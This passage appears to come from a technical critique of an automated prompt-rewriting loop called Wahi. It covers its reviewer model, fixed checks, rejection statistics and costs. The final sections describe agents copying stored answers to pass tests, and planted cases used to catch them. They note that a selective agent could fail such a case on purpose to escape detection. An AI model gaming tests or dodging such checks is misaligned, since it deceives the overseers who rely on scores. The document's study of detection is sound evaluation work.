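- makes the prompt unreadable to the program that uses it, or changes the required output format.

The teacher cannot overrule a rejection. The drafting model gets three attempts to fix the problem. If all three fail, the system returns to the last working version.

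The limits on size make it harder for the loop to memorise its training cases one narrow rule at a time. The teacher also checks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for names that occur in only one case. It is harder to judge whether a rule is too specific. For example, a 12-month limit on a contract is a good rule if company policy sets it, but a bad one if the model inferred it from three failed cases. The wording can be the same either way, so Wahi leaves this judgement to the teacher, which is a language model and can be wrong.

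After applying an edit, the system reruns the training cases and withdraws the edit if the pass rate falls and further attempts do not repair it. This is little more than greedy acceptance, since it keeps edits that have no effect and, with a set of 17 cases, will also keep many harmful ones.

Running fixed checks first saves money, because they cost almost nothing and can reject a bad edit before it is tested. In a run with 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing the edit used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the result used about 45 million.

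Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of cases, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversions. Six followed falls in the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. Of the other seven, three involved edits that told the system to use tools, two involved edits with too many examples, one involved an edit that replaced a rubric with a placeholder, and one involved a case that no honest system could pass. The teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, so its approval was a poor guide to how an edit would perform.

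Some of the 13 do not fit Wahi's description of them as bad changes that the system prevented. The two edits with too many examples seem to have followed the drafting model's instructions, which allowed three examples when the check allowed one. A person, not a fixed check, caught the placeholder rubric. In the run with 100 cases, no check rejected anything. Nobody ran the same loop without the checks, so it is unknown whether they improved the final prompts.

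The last of the 13 involved a *planted case*, which has a reference answer that no honest analysis could produce. Agents sometimes find stored answers and copy them. Those agents pass a planted case, which an honest agent would fail, so a perfect score is a reason to investigate. The first such case arose by accident, when its author marked a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal breach of the rules. Wahi now deliberately includes one in each set.

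A planted case works even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers, although a more selective agent could fail it deliberately. The case also has to be kept out of the failures that the rewriting model sees. Otherwise the model may write a rule to fix it, as it would for any other failure, such as a rule to report full stops as fatal breaches.
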